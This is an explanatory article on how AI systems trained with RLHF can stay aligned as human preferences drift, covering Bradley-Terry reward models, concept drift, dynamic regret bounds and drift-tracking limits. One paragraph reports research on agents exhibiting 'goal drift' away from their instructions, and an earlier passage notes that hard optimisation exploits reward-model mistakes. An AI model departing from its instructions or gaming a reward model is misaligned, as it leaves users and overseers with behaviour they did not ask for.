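# Keeping an AI system aligned while human preferences drift over time

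## What does it mean to stay aligned with preferences that change?

Preference drift is change over time in what people want from an AI system. It is a problem for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, because developers train a system on judgments people gave at a particular time, and other people then use it for months or years. If people change their minds during that time, the system suits them less and less, even though it has not changed.

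Two fields of research bear on the problem. Online learning, a branch of machine learning, studies how well a learner can do when the right answer keeps changing. Survey research measures how fast opinions change and how reliably people report them. Applying either to alignment requires some background on how an AI system learns human preferences.

### How a system learns what people want

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers start with a language model, a program that generates text, and train it to answer questions instead of just continuing the text it is given. They then show people pairs of answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those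 choices. Finally, they adjust the language model by trial and error until its answers score well on the reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, but it is still one of the main ways people's preferences shape the model.

Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. A comparison gives no score, though, and the last step needs one. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score $r$ and makes the chance of preferring answer $i$ to answer $j$ depend only on the difference between their scores:

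$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

With equal scores the chance is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so the scores have no natural zero. To fit the reward model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, with $r_c$ the score of the chosen answer and $r_r$ that of the rejected one, they minimise

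$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

and average over all the pairs. In practice the reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, so it can also score answers that nobody ever compared.

The last step maximises the average score minus a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and optimising hard against it tends to exploit its mistakes. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, so everything below applies to it too.

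Lambert writes that once training has levelled off, the result is often the final model that users get. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for updating language models, describes the traditional pipeline as a single pass over a fixed set of preferences, which must be rerun in full to take in later changes. Industry practice is a little more flexible than this, since companies train in several stages, release new versions, and collect some preferences from people using their products. But each version is still a snapshot of earlier preferences and does not change between releases. Feedback from other AI models now supplements human feedback, in a proportion the leading companies do not disclose, but it does not solve this problem because the judging model also learned its standards at some earlier date.

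The Bradley-Terry formula does not account for when a preference was given. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) points out that when data is collected over a long period, a model without time in it treats changes of mind as noise in the labels and gives outdated answers the same weight as recent ones. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B in the first half of data collection, and only 10% do in the second half, with equal numbers of comparisons in each. The pooled data split evenly, so the reward model gives A and B equal scores, as it would if everyone had been indifferent all along. Yet 90% of people prefer B when the model is released.

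Son and colleagues fix the formula by letting the score depend on the time $t$ at which the person made the choice, so $r_i$ becomes $r_i(t)$. This doesn't specify how the score changes over time, or whether a given fluctuation in the data reflects a change in the score.

### Four things that look like change

Engineers who work with data streams call the general phenomenon concept drift, and they distinguish real drift, a change in the right output for a given input, from virtual drift, a change only in which inputs turn up. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines real drift as a change in the distribution of outputs given the inputs, and virtual drift as a change in the distribution of the inputs. Preference drift is real drift, as when users ask a chatbot the same medical questions but come to prefer blunter answers. If they only start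 asking more medical questions, that is virtual drift.

Preference drift can be gradual. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) gives the example of a newspaper reader who wants more and more property news as she warms to the idea of buying a flat. Researchers distinguish two kinds of gradual drift. In one, an old and a new preference coexist and the new one slowly takes over. In the other, often called incremental drift, a single preference changes through many small steps. The two can be hard to tell apart in a whole population, because an average that rises slowly from 40% to 60% may come from many people each changing slightly or from fewer people each switching completely.

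Drift can also be abrupt. The same reader is assigned to write about meat prices in New Zealand, and overnight she wants articles on a subject she had never cared about. For AI systems, the trigger might be a scandal, a new law or a newly discovered failure. In the formal definition, a drift has a starting point and an end point, and an abrupt drift has width zero. The distinction matters because old feedback loses its value differently in each case. After an abrupt shift, all earlier feedback is misleading, and only feedback given since the shift is good. During a gradual drift, feedback becomes outdated slowly, so last month's is still mostly right. Old preferences may also return, as when the reader finishes her assignment, and data that looked worthless becomes useful again.

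Measured preferences can shift because different people are being asked, even if nobody has changed their mind. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compare 28 language models in conversation. Age divided them more than ethnicity or politics did. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked second among Britons aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those over 55; in the United States, it ranked first and fifth in the same age groups. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed by 2.8 places from its overall rank. A company that switched from recruiting students to recruiting pensioners would see its rankings shift, and might mistake this for a change in tastes.

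Researchers can avoid that mistake by keeping the mix of people constant, or correct for it afterwards, as Petrova and colleagues did by weighting their results to census figures. But if the system's users have become older, and not just the sample, then what the users want has changed, even if no individual has changed their mind. Son and colleagues therefore count a changing audience among the causes of preference drift.

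People's answers also contain noise, meaning they vary for reasons unrelated to what people want. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs of answers again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it only slightly better.

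It would be odd to read this as a third of all preferences reversing within three days, and the Bradley-Terry model shows why nobody needs to. Take a person who favours one answer, never wavers in that, and picks it 80% of the time on any given occasion. The chance of two matching choices is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. So a perfectly constant preference, plus an ordinary amount of noise, is enough to produce the observed agreement. (Real comparisons differ in difficulty, and the sample is tiny, so the match should not be taken for a measurement.)

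Other work finds the same kind of inconsistency in different settings. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people over several sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. When a question was repeated, people departed from their own usual answer about 6 to 20% of the time on average, depending on the question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in two widely used datasets of human ratings, the same person sometimes gave clearly different scores to very similar items.

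Noise does not count as drift, and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) excludes one-off random deviations from the definition. The two are hard to tell apart at first because we can observe only people's answers, not their preferences, and the first signs of a gradual drift look exactly like a few stray errors. More data eventually distinguishes them. Averaging over a longer stretch of feedback cancels noise, but it adds error when preferences drift because it includes answers from a time when people wanted something else.

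All of this concerns change in people's preferences, but a separate literature uses very similar terms for change in the AI system. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks by themselves), uses "goal drift" for an agent's tendency to depart from its instructions as a task goes on. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) finds that recent agents mostly keep to their goal under pressure in a stock-trading simulation, but often drift when they continue from the record of a weaker agent that has drifted. *Value Drifts* (2025) traces how a model's stances on contested topics shift during training. That work studies how systems depart from a fixed target, whereas the problem here is that the target itself moves. A perfectly stable system would be affected most, because it would not change with people's preferences.

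### Static and dynamic regret

Measuring how well a system keeps up with changing preferences requires a standard of comparison, and online learning supplies two. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) describes the setting as a game over $T$ rounds. In round $t$ the learner makes a choice $x_t$, incurs a loss $\ell_t(x_t)$, and receives some feedback before the next round. The loss function can change from round to round, so a choice that was good in one round may be bad in the next. For an AI system, one can think of a round as a request, the choice as the system's answer, and the loss as the distance between that answer and what people want at the time.

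Static regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight, held fixed for all the rounds:

$$R^{\text{static}}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(x_t) - \min_{u} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(u)$$

Regret is only a difference between two sums. The statistician Leonard Savage, to whom Orabona traces the idea, disliked the word because he found it too emotional.

One fixed choice may seem a strange yardstick, but it has a natural origin. Imagine guessing numbers that somebody draws at random from an unchanging distribution, with the squared error as the loss. The best policy is to guess the mean every time, so the right comparison really is with a single number. Once the distribution can change, this reasoning no longer holds. Dynamic regret therefore compares the learner with a whole sequence of choices $u_1, \ldots, u_T$, which may differ from round to round:

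$$R^{\text{dynamic}}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(x_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(u_t)$$

Usually $u_t$ is the best choice in round $t$, and it has that meaning below unless another sequence is named. A constant sequence is also allowed, so a guarantee that covers changing sequences covers the fixed choice too, but a guarantee for the fixed choice does not extend to changing sequences.

A toy case shows how much static and dynamic regret can differ. Suppose that over 100 rounds, people want answer A for the first 50 and answer B for the last 50, and each wrong answer adds a loss of 1. A system that always answers A has a total loss of 50. Its static regret is 0, because always answering B would also give a loss of 50, so no fixed choice does better. Its dynamic regret is 50, because giving the right answer in every round would give a loss of 0. Tossing a coin in every round would, on average, do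 as well as this system.

After round 50, the static regret is 0 because the system has made no mistakes. After round 75, the system has been wrong 25 times in a row, but "always B" would have been wrong 50 times, so "always A" is still the best fixed choice and the regret is still 0. Every answer in the second half is wrong, yet the regret would begin to rise only after round 100.

For comparison, another system gives the answer people wanted in the previous round, starting with A. The table also includes a second public whose preference changes more often, alternating between A and B.

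| What people want | System | Total loss | Static regret | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for 50 rounds, then B for 50 | Always A | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| A for 50 rounds, then B for 50 | Repeats the last wanted answer | 1 | −49 | 1 |
| A and B in alternation | Always A | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| A and B in alternation | Repeats the last wanted answer | 99 | 49 | 99 |

If the public's preference switches once, the copying system is wrong only in round 51, and its static regret is negative because it beats every fixed choice. If the preference alternates every round, the same system is wrong in every round but the first. So we can infer very little about how well a system follows changing preferences from a guarantee against the best fixed choice, and its performance depends on how those preferences change.

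The copying system also does badly when reports are noisy. The table doesn't show this because it assumes the system always learns what people really wanted in the previous round. Suppose people want A in all 100 rounds, but one report in five is wrong, as with the steady but noisy person above. Copying the last report now gives about 20 wrong answers, while "always A" gives none. Reacting quickly helps a learner keep up with drift but also makes it follow mistaken reports, and it has to choose how quickly to react without knowing whether it is dealing with drift or noise.

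This leaves three questions. First, what dynamic regret can a learner guarantee when it does not know how the target will move? The example of the alternating public suggests that any useful guarantee has to depend on how much the target moves. Second, how much drift is tolerable when feedback is noisy and arrives at a limited rate? Third, how much do preferences drift, after correcting for changes in the sample and inconsistent answers? The first two questions are mathematical, while answering the third requires data from people who were asked the same thing more than once, over days and over decades. None of the answers would settle whether a system should follow a given change, which is harder to decide when the system helped cause it.

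## What can be guaranteed against a moving target?

No learner can guarantee low dynamic regret if the target can move in any way. Suppose a fair coin flip before each round determines whether people want A or B. On average, every learner is then wrong half the time, while the sequence of best choices is never wrong, so dynamic regret grows by half a point per round. Past feedback has to carry some information about the next round, so all the guarantees below assume a limit on the target's total movement.

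Researchers usually aim for sublinear regret, meaning total regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$. If total regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the average per round is $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is 1% after 10,000 rounds and 0.1% after a million. If total regret grows in proportion to $T$, the average never improves. Most results in this field give only the order of growth, without constant factors.

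### Two measures of movement

Path length is the distance travelled by the sequence of choices $u_1, \ldots, u_T$ that the learner is compared with:

$$P_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \|u_t - u_{t-1}\|$$

Each choice is a point in space, such as a list of numbers that set how long, blunt or cautious an answer is, and the double bars stand for ordinary distance. If answer A sits at 0 and answer B at 1, the path length is 1 when the public's preference switches once between them, and 99 when it alternates every round for 100 rounds.

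The variation budget, which Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, introduced, limits the change in the losses instead:

$$\sum_{t=2}^{T} \max_{x} |\ell_t(x) - \ell_{t-1}(x)| \le V_T$$

Each round uses up as much of the budget as the largest change in any single choice's loss since the previous round, and these amounts add up across rounds. If losses run from 0 to 1, a complete reversal of preferences uses up 1 unit, whether it happens all at once or in a thousand small steps.

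Path length and variation can disagree badly. When support for A slips from 51% to 49%, the best choice switches from A to B, so the path length is large. The variation is small because the loss from either answer has hardly changed, and a learner that ignores the shift does little harm. If users become more critical of every answer by the same amount, the losses change but the best choice doesn't, so a learner that ignores the shift does no harm.

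### Online gradient descent

The simplest method with a guarantee is online gradient descent. After each round the learner looks at the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, and moves a little way in the opposite direction:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left[x_t - \eta \nabla \ell_t(x_t)\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the learner to the nearest allowed point if the step leads outside the set of allowed choices. The analysis assumes that no two allowed choices are more than $D$ apart, that the gradient is never longer than $G$, and that the losses are convex, or bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

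Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, give a short proof of what this method achieves. It follows the distance between the learner's choice $x_t$ and the choice $u_t$ it is compared with. Whenever the learner's loss is higher, the step tends to bring it closer to $u_t$, apart from some overshoot:

$$\ell_t(x_t) - \ell_t(u_t) \le \frac{\|x_t - u_t\|^2 - \|x_{t+1} - u_t\|^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2}{2}$$

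Now add this up over all rounds. If $u_t$ never moves, almost all the distances cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If $u_t$ moves between rounds, the cancellation is incomplete, and each move leaves a remainder of at most $D/\eta$ times the distance moved. The total is

$$R^{\text{dynamic}}_T \le \frac{7D^2}{4\eta} + \frac{D P_T}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T G^2}{2}$$

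The first term is the regret from finding the target, the second from following it, and the third from overshooting it. Larger steps reduce the first two and increase the third, so the best step size depends on how far the target moves. If $P_T$ is unknown, setting $\eta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ gives regret of order $\sqrt{T}(1+P_T)$, as Martin Zinkevich showed in 2003. If $P_T$ is known in advance, setting $\eta$ in proportion to $\sqrt{(1+P_T)/T}$ gives regret of order $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$. With a path length of 100, the second bound is about ten times smaller than the first.

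The table gives the bound on average regret per round over a million rounds. $D$ and $G$ are both 1, so no choice can be worse than the best one by more than 1. Each column uses the step size that is ideal for one of the three path lengths.

| Path length | Step 0.0019 (ideal for 0) | Step 0.014 (ideal for 100) | Step 0.14 (ideal for 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 7% |
| 100 | 5.5% | 1.4% | 7% |
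| 10,000 | no guarantee | 71% | 14% |

A learner designed for a fixed target loses its guarantee altogether if the target moves fast. The penalty is milder for a learner designed for a fast target when the target stays fixed, though 7% is still large. Learners usually shrink their steps towards zero as training goes on, which suits a fixed target. Besbes and colleagues warn that this can do poorly on a moving one, because the learner eventually almost stops responding.

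### Ader and the lower bound

Zhang and colleagues proved that no method can beat $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$ by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They divide the rounds into equal blocks and let the comparison sequence move only between blocks. Within a block of length $L$, the losses can be as unpredictable as coin tosses. The learner then breaks even on average, while whichever fixed choice happened to be luckier finishes ahead by something of order $\sqrt{L}$. With a path length of 100, there can be 100 such blocks of 10,000 rounds, and the learner falls behind by at least 50 in each, or at least 5,000 in total. Online gradient descent with the ideal step size guarantees about 14,300 in the same case, so a better method could improve that guarantee by less than a factor of three.

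Nobody knows the path length beforehand, so Zhang and colleagues propose a method called Ader (adaptive learning for dynamic environment) that avoids having to guess it. Ader runs several copies of online gradient descent in parallel, each with twice the step size of the one before. For a million rounds, 11 copies are enough to ensure that, whatever the path length, one copy has a step size within a factor of two of the ideal.

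Ader's choice in each round is a weighted average of the copies' choices. When the loss becomes known, Ader multiplies the weight of each copy by $e^{-\alpha \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss of that copy's choice and $\alpha$ is a fixed constant, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Copies that do badly soon have almost no weight. Ader's regret is of order $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$, which matches the lower bound.

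In the example with a path length of 100, the guarantee is about 2.3% per round, compared with 1.4% for a learner that knew the path length. Most of the difference comes from using a step size that is only roughly right, and the weighting adds little more than 0.1%. A refined version needs only one gradient per round for all the copies together, so not knowing the path length adds little computation.

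Ader's guarantee holds for every comparison sequence at once, which is useful when feedback is noisy. If people always want A but one report in five is wrong, the choice that best fits each round's report flips between A and B. Zhang and colleagues object to comparing a learner only with such choices, because this leads to overfitting when the losses are random samples from one fixed distribution. The sensible comparison here is "always A", which never changes and so has a path length of zero. Ader's regret against it is small, and nobody has to specify that it is the right comparison.

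### The limit on steady drift

Besbes and colleagues study a learner that sees either the gradient at its own choice or the loss of that choice, plus random error that averages to zero. They found that if the variation budget $V_T$ grows in proportion to $T$, so does every learner's worst-case regret. If $V_T$ grows more slowly than $T$, sublinear regret is possible. The target can still make an occasional large jump, or keep moving forever in steps that gradually shrink.

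They also worked out how fast regret must grow. The table includes strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at some minimum rate in every direction, as squared error does.

| Losses | Noisy feedback on | Regret, fixed target | Regret, moving target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | Gradient | $\sqrt{T}$ | $V_T^{1/3} T^{2/3}$ |
| Strongly convex | Gradient | $\log T$ | $\sqrt{V_T T}$ |
| Strongly convex | Loss | $\sqrt{T}$ | $V_T^{1/3} T^{2/3}$ |

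One can derive the rate in the first row from a crude strategy: restarting, every $m$ rounds, any learner that does well against a fixed target, and discarding all earlier feedback. This hurts performance in two ways.

The first source of regret is learning. In a block of $m$ rounds, the learner's regret against the best fixed choice for that block is of order $\sqrt{m}$. There are $T/m$ blocks, so the total is of order $T/\sqrt{m}$. More frequent restarts increase this total because the learner has to start learning again in each block.

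The second is the cost of drift, since even the best fixed choice for a block falls behind when the target moves during the block. Let $V_j$ be the total change in the losses during block $j$, and consider the choice that was best at the start. Its loss may have risen by $V_j$ since then, and the loss of some rival may have fallen by $V_j$, so it is never more than $2V_j$ worse than the best choice of the round. Over $m$ rounds that makes $2mV_j$, and over all the blocks $2mV_T$. Leaving out the factor of 2, the sum of both costs is

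$$\frac{T}{\sqrt{m}} + m V_T$$

Longer blocks reduce the first term and increase the second. The two terms are equal at $m = (T/V_T)^{2/3}$, where each is $V_T^{1/3} T^{2/3}$. This is also the best block length, up to a constant.

With a million rounds and a variation budget of 10, equivalent to ten complete reversals, the learner should restart about every 2,150 rounds. Regret is then of order 21,500, or about 2% per round. With a budget of 1,000, the learner should restart every 100 rounds, and regret is of order 100,000, or 10% per round. A hundredfold increase in drift makes regret about five times larger.

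These percentages leave out constants that are large enough to matter. When $D$ and $G$ equal 1, the bound in the proof is 7 times the rate, which turns 2% into 15% and 10% into 70%. The restarting strategy did far better than that in simulations, where regret was between 0.05 and 0.94 times $\sqrt{T}$ with noisy gradients and a fixed variation budget. The formulas are therefore a better guide to how the error changes with drift than to its exact size.

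Restarting looks wasteful, and a learner can avoid it by using online gradient descent with a constant step size proportional to $(V_T/T)^{1/3}$, which achieves the same rate. But no method can achieve a better rate, because noise can hide small changes. Besbes and colleagues prove this by imagining an opponent who tosses a coin at the start of each block to choose between two nearly flat losses, one sloping gently up and the other gently down. In the example with a budget of 1,000, the blocks last about 100 rounds and the slopes are about 0.1 and −0.1. If a single reading of the slope has a typical error of 1, the average of 100 readings still has a typical error of 0.1, as large as the slope itself. Even at the end of a block, the learner gets the direction wrong about one time in six, and it does worse earlier in the block. The opponent then tosses the coin again, so what the learner has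 found out about the slope doesn't help it in the next block.

One large, obvious switch is much easier to handle. It has a path length of 1, so Ader's regret is of order $\sqrt{2T}$, or about 1,400 over a million rounds. The worst-case regret for the same variation budget is 10,000, because the opponent may spread the variation over many changes that are each too small to notice. For AI systems, this suggests that a slow shift in taste may be more of a problem than a scandal that turns users against a certain kind of answer overnight.

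Dividing the rate by $T$ gives the average regret per round:

$$\frac{V_T^{1/3} T^{2/3}}{T} = \left(\frac{V_T}{T}\right)^{1/3}$$

Only the ratio $V_T/T$, the average change per round, remains. Chen, Wang and Wang (2018), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization under L_{p,q}-Variation Measures*, define variation as this average. Against a fixed target, a learner can bring its average regret arbitrarily close to zero by collecting more feedback. But if preferences drift at a steady rate, $V_T$ grows in proportion to $T$, so the ratio and the error stay the same no matter how many rounds are added. To halve the error, drift per round must be eight times slower, or four times slower when losses are strongly convex and the exponent is 1/2.

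Each round is one piece of feedback, so if opinion moves at a given speed per year, a developer who collects feedback eight times as often has an eighth as much drift per round. Collecting feedback more often therefore reduces the permanent error, but collecting it for longer at the same rate does not.

Sublinear regret is thus the wrong goal under steady drift. *Accelerated Proximal Gradient Method for Non-Strongly Convex Time-Varying Optimization* (2026) considers losses that may change by up to $\delta$ every round. It notes that regret bounds are not sublinear in that case and instead bounds the error in each round. How much drift per round a learner can tolerate at a given level of error is a separate question.

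### The price of not knowing the drift

The restarting strategy needs $V_T$ to choose its block length, and a bad guess can greatly increase regret. Besbes and colleagues give an example with strongly convex losses and noisy readings of the loss. The learner is tuned for a variation budget of 1, but the true budget is $T^{1/4}$. Its regret is then of order $T^{11/12}$, instead of the $T^{3/4}$ that the right block length would have given. Over a million rounds, the true budget is about 32, and average regret is 32% instead of 3%. The learner restarts every 10,000 rounds instead of about every 1,000, so its feedback is mostly out of date.

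Overestimating the budget also increases regret. If a learner plans for a budget of 1,000, it restarts every 100 rounds. Even if preferences never change, its regret is of order 10% per round, compared with 0.1% for a learner that never restarts.

Adaptive algorithms avoid most of this in the same way as Ader, except that their copies differ in when they started instead of in step size. *Dynamic Regret of Strongly Adaptive Methods* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2017) analyses learners that keep launching new copies and weight them by recent performance. A copy that started recently has learned only from recent preferences, which is a handicap while nothing changes and an advantage right after a shift. To save computation, the learner retires most copies on a schedule. In one version, it keeps only 18 at round 486: those that began at rounds 481 to 486, at 410, 420 and so on up to 480, and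 at 100, 200, 300 and 400.

Such a learner has low static regret on every stretch of time. It therefore does about as well as a learner given the best possible division of the timeline into blocks, including blocks of unequal length. For convex losses its regret is of order $V_T^{1/3} T^{2/3} \log^{1/3} T$. The last factor, which arises because the learner doesn't know $V_T$, is about 2.4 for a million rounds.

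Some later algorithms vary both the starting times and the step sizes. *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* (Zhang, Lu and Yang, 2020) presents algorithms that guarantee low dynamic regret over any interval, not just the whole period. This would matter to users because a system with low total regret over two years can still have been badly out of step with their preferences for one month. For curved losses, *Dynamic Regret for Strongly Adaptive Methods and Optimality of Online KRR* (2021) shows that methods of this family control regret in terms of both path length and variation, so the developer does not have to choose which measure better describes the drift.

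All this depends on the learner finding out how the other copies would have done. It can do so if it sees the whole loss function after each round, because it can then score choices it never made. If it gets only a noisy reading of the loss at its own choice, it cannot easily tell how much the losses have changed, and adapting to an unknown $V_T$ in that setting was still an open problem in 2018.

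*Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) studies a setting of this kind, in which a learner picks one option per round and sees only that option's reward. A previously inferior option can become the best without changing the reward of the one in use. Even without noise, the learner can't detect this unless it keeps trying options it estimates to be worse. This creates a trade-off between regret while nothing changes and regret after a hidden improvement. The paper derives the best achievable balance for a family of problems with one such improvement. Similarly, if a chatbot always gives long answers, users' ratings of those answers may not reveal that they have come to prefer short ones.

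### Better rates since 2025

The bound $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$ is the best possible for convex losses in general, so recent work has looked for types of loss that allow a tighter one. One line of research uses exp-concavity, a weaker condition than strong convexity. It requires the loss to curve along its own gradient but allows it to be flat in other directions. Squared error and the logistic loss used to fit reward models both have this property, as long as predictions are linear in the parameters being adjusted and stay within a bounded range.

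For such losses, regret can grow like $T^{1/3} P_T^{2/3}$, which researchers had known since 2021. What they did not know was the effect of $d$, the number of quantities the learner has to adjust. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Dimension-Optimal Dynamic Regret in Exp-Concave Online Learning*, settled this in October 2026 with an algorithm that does not need to know the path length. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is of order

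$$d + \min\left\{d^{1/3} T^{1/3} P_T^{2/3},\ \sqrt{T P_T},\ T\right\}$$

and they proved that no algorithm can do better once $T$ exceeds roughly $d^2$. An AI research system at Peking University did nearly all of the work. The best earlier results had a factor of $d$ in 2025 and of $d^{2/3}$ in September 2026 in place of $d^{1/3}$.

The new rate improves on the general one only for small problems. With a million rounds, a path length of 100 and $d = 10$, the general rate gives 1% per round, ignoring constants and logarithms. The 2025 rate for exp-concave losses is worse, at 2%, the September 2026 rate also gives 1%, and the new one gives about 0.5%. The advantage shrinks as $d$ grows and disappears at $d = 100$. A model of a few broad preferences, such as length, tone and caution, might benefit, but a language model with billions of adjustable numbers is far too large.

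The proof that $d$ must matter uses feedback about one quantity at a time. A complaint about tone contains no information about whether answers are too long, so when people's wishes change in many ways at once, the learner has to discover each change separately.

Another line of research concerns smooth losses, whose gradients change only gradually from one choice to the next. Yu and Zhao (2026), in *A Simple and Unified Method for Gradient-Variation Regret*, work with the total squared change in the gradients,

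$$W_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \max_x \|\nabla \ell_t(x) - \nabla \ell_{t-1}(x)\|^2$$

(they write it $V_T$, but it is not the variation budget). Regret is then of order $\sqrt{(1 + W_T + P_T)(1 + P_T)}$. The rate itself dates from 2024, but they reach it much more simply, by adding a penalty to the loss for moving away from the previous choice. Their method works with a broad class of existing algorithms.

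If the gradients change by 0.01 per round for a million rounds, $W_T$ is 100. With a path length of 100, the formula then gives about 140, compared with 10,000 for the general bound. But when each loss comes from one person's answer, noise makes the gradients differ greatly from one round to the next, even if preferences are steady. $W_T$ is then of the same order as $T$, and the bound is no better than the general one. To get the smaller bound, a developer would have to average many people's answers in every round.

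### What the assumptions exclude

The most serious restriction is that the loss must be convex. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, and gradient descent may settle far from the best solution, so none of these theorems covers retraining a whole language model. They can apply to a small part of a system, such as one that scores answers with an adjustable weighted sum of fixed features. For the rest, they are a guide to what might happen.

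The theorems also limit how bad a single choice can be by assuming that the set of choices and the gradients are bounded. *Gradient-Variation Regret Bounds for Unconstrained Online Learning* (2026) is part of a line of work that drops the assumption of a bounded set. But regret is still a total, and a low total can include disastrous choices. An average regret of 0.1% of the maximum over a million rounds could include a thousand of the worst possible answers, so a guarantee about averages is not enough where a single error could kill someone.

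The guarantees also require the noise in the feedback to average out to zero. If the people who give feedback differ systematically from the people who use the system, collecting more feedback will not remove the bias, and a learner with low regret will follow the preferences of the wrong group. The feedback must also contain a loss or a gradient, which comparisons between two answers do not directly provide.

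The learner in these models gets feedback after every round and adjusts before the next one. A language model that stays the same between releases doesn't adjust, so the drift term in the restart calculation applies to it in full, with $m$ as the number of requests between releases. Even a model that was perfect at release could accumulate regret of up to $2mV_j$ by the next release, where $V_j$ is the change in preferences between the two.

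## How fast can preferences drift before a system loses them?

Dynamic regret is a total, and under steady drift it keeps growing for as long as the system runs. A developer might instead choose an acceptable error rate and ask how much drift is compatible with it. *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (Helmbold and Long, 1994) introduces this question with the story of Rip van Winkle, who slept for 20 years and woke up out of step with the world. He would have coped better if he had woken for one day every week, or even every year, and the question is how long he could sleep at a time without losing touch.

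### The tracking model

In Helmbold and Long's model, a hidden rule gives every example one of two labels. For an AI system, an example could be a request paired with a possible answer, labeled 1 if people would currently accept the answer and 0 if they wouldn't. In each round the learner gets a random example, predicts its label, and then sees the correct one. The rule may change between rounds, but the old and new rules can disagree on at most a share $\Delta$ of examples, called the drift rate. If $\Delta$ is 1 in 1,000, people may change their verdict on at most one in a thousand of these pairs from one round to the next.

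An opponent chooses the whole sequence of rules in advance. The learner succeeds if, after some initial period, its chance of a mistake is at most $\varepsilon$ in every round. This criterion is stricter than requiring low total regret, and it doesn't require convex losses. The basic model assumes that users keep asking the same kinds of question.

The learner also needs some idea of what the rule can look like. If any rule were possible, the learner could infer nothing about new examples from past labels. The usual measure of how varied a set of rules is is its VC dimension $d$ (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way.

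Suppose people accept every answer below some maximum length, and only the maximum is unknown. Changing the maximum can make any single answer acceptable or unacceptable, but no maximum accepts the longer of two answers and rejects the shorter, so $d = 1$. If there is also an unknown minimum length, $d = 2$, because no pair of limits accepts a short answer and a long one but rejects one in between.

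A more realistic rule multiplies each of $n$ features by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Researchers call it a halfspace because it divides the space of examples in two with a flat boundary. The VC dimension of these rules is $n + 1$, or 100 with 99 features. The first 100 labels could then be useless for prediction, because some halfspace might fit them whatever they were.

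### Too little data or stale data

Helmbold and Long's learner keeps a window of the $m$ most recent labels and predicts with the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. Its error has two sources.

One problem is that the window may contain too little data. Suppose for now that all labels are correct and the rule isn't changing. A wrong rule that errs on a share $\varepsilon$ of examples fits all $m$ labels with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is about $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There may be infinitely many wrong rules, but a set with VC dimension $d$ can label $m$ examples in at most about $m^d$ different ways. The chance that any such rule fits all the labels is therefore around $m^d e^{-\varepsilon m}$, which becomes tiny once $\varepsilon m$ is well above $d \log m$. Ignoring the logarithm, the error after $m$ labels is about $d/m$.

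The other source is stale data. The rule may have changed on a share $\Delta m$ of examples since the oldest label in the window, so altogether

$$\text{error} \approx \frac{d}{m} + \Delta m$$

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. They are equal at $m = \sqrt{d/\Delta}$, where each is $\sqrt{d\Delta}$. The drift rate must therefore be of order $\varepsilon^2/d$ or less to keep the error at $\varepsilon$.

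Noisy labels make the first term shrink more slowly. If even the best rule disagrees with many labels, the learner can't reject a rule because of a few mistakes. It has to compare error rates, and an error rate estimated from $m$ labels is typically off by something like $1/\sqrt{m}$. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give the resulting trade-off:

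$$\text{error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + \Delta m$$

The two terms are now equal at $m = (d/\Delta^2)^{1/3}$, where each is $(d\Delta)^{1/3}$, the same cube root as in the restart calculation. The system can therefore tolerate drift of order $\varepsilon^3/d$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error beyond that of the best available rule, since no learner can predict the noise itself.

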